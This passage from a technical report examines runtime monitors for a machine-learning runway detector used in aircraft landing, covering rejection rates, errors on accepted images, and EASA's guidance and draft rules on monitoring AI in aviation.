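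The experiment treats every image separately, so the share of images rejected also doesn't show how long the system would go without a usable prediction. A camera takes many images during a landing, and losing one between two good ones may not matter. But fog or a wrong descent angle affects many images in a row, and a gap of several seconds close to the ground could force the crew to abandon the landing.

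Rejecting an image is worthwhile if it does less than 23.8% as much harm as an undetected error. One could therefore argue that even 40.8% is acceptable during landing, when an error is much worse than a rejection. But if rejections did almost no harm by comparison, rejecting images at random would also be worthwhile, and the best policy would be not to use the detector at all. The monitors are worth having only if they let the aircraft use the detector safely, and the detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Some of those errors may be boxes that fit slightly too loosely, but low availability is clearly not the only obstacle.

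### What EASA asks of monitors

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has no binding rules on such monitors yet. Its most detailed finished guidance is Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and one of its use cases is a visual landing guidance system, developed with the company Daedalean.

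Several objectives in Issue 02 concern monitoring while the system runs. The developer should design the system so that it can:

- check that inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both the range and the distribution of their parameters
- check that outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- give a level of confidence in each output, and check that it is high enough
- record the results of these checks

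The position monitor checks the range of the inputs, and the image monitor checks part of their distribution. EASA wants these checks because the developer guarantees the model's performance only inside the design domain. Hodge and colleagues likewise say that the guarantees in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, no longer hold outside that domain. A position monitor can therefore be necessary even if, as in the runway test, the model is nearly as accurate outside the domain as inside it. If the aim is to catch errors, its flags on correct predictions are false warnings, but they correctly show that the aircraft has left the conditions the safety case covers.

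EASA also expects that developers won't always be able to explain a model fully or show that its training was adequate. In that case, they should consider an extra layer of protection. For example, they could monitor the model's output in real time and, when something is wrong, disable the AI system and let a traditional backup take over. The user may also get a switch to turn the function off. Such a layer can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

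This extra layer may need to be independent of the machine learning component. That is a problem for the activation monitor, because it reads the detector's activations, and the noise test shows that one fault can cause errors in both. The position monitor doesn't use the camera, so image noise can't affect it.

None of these monitoring objectives sets a maximum rate of false warnings, so a system could include all the required checks and still reject two images in five. The requirements for the landing system and its backup would have to set the minimum availability.

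Data recorded in service could supply some of the missing evidence. EASA wants enough data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around each deviation and to follow longer-term trends, such as whether the inputs have drifted from the original assumptions. For a landing system, these records could show how often real approaches leave the cone and how long the rejections last.

EASA is still developing its rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

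EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. A pilot on board can take over when a monitor rejects the runway detector's output, but an aircraft with nobody on board would need a backup that can finish or abandon the landing by itself. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking every applicant how they will detect and manage falling performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.
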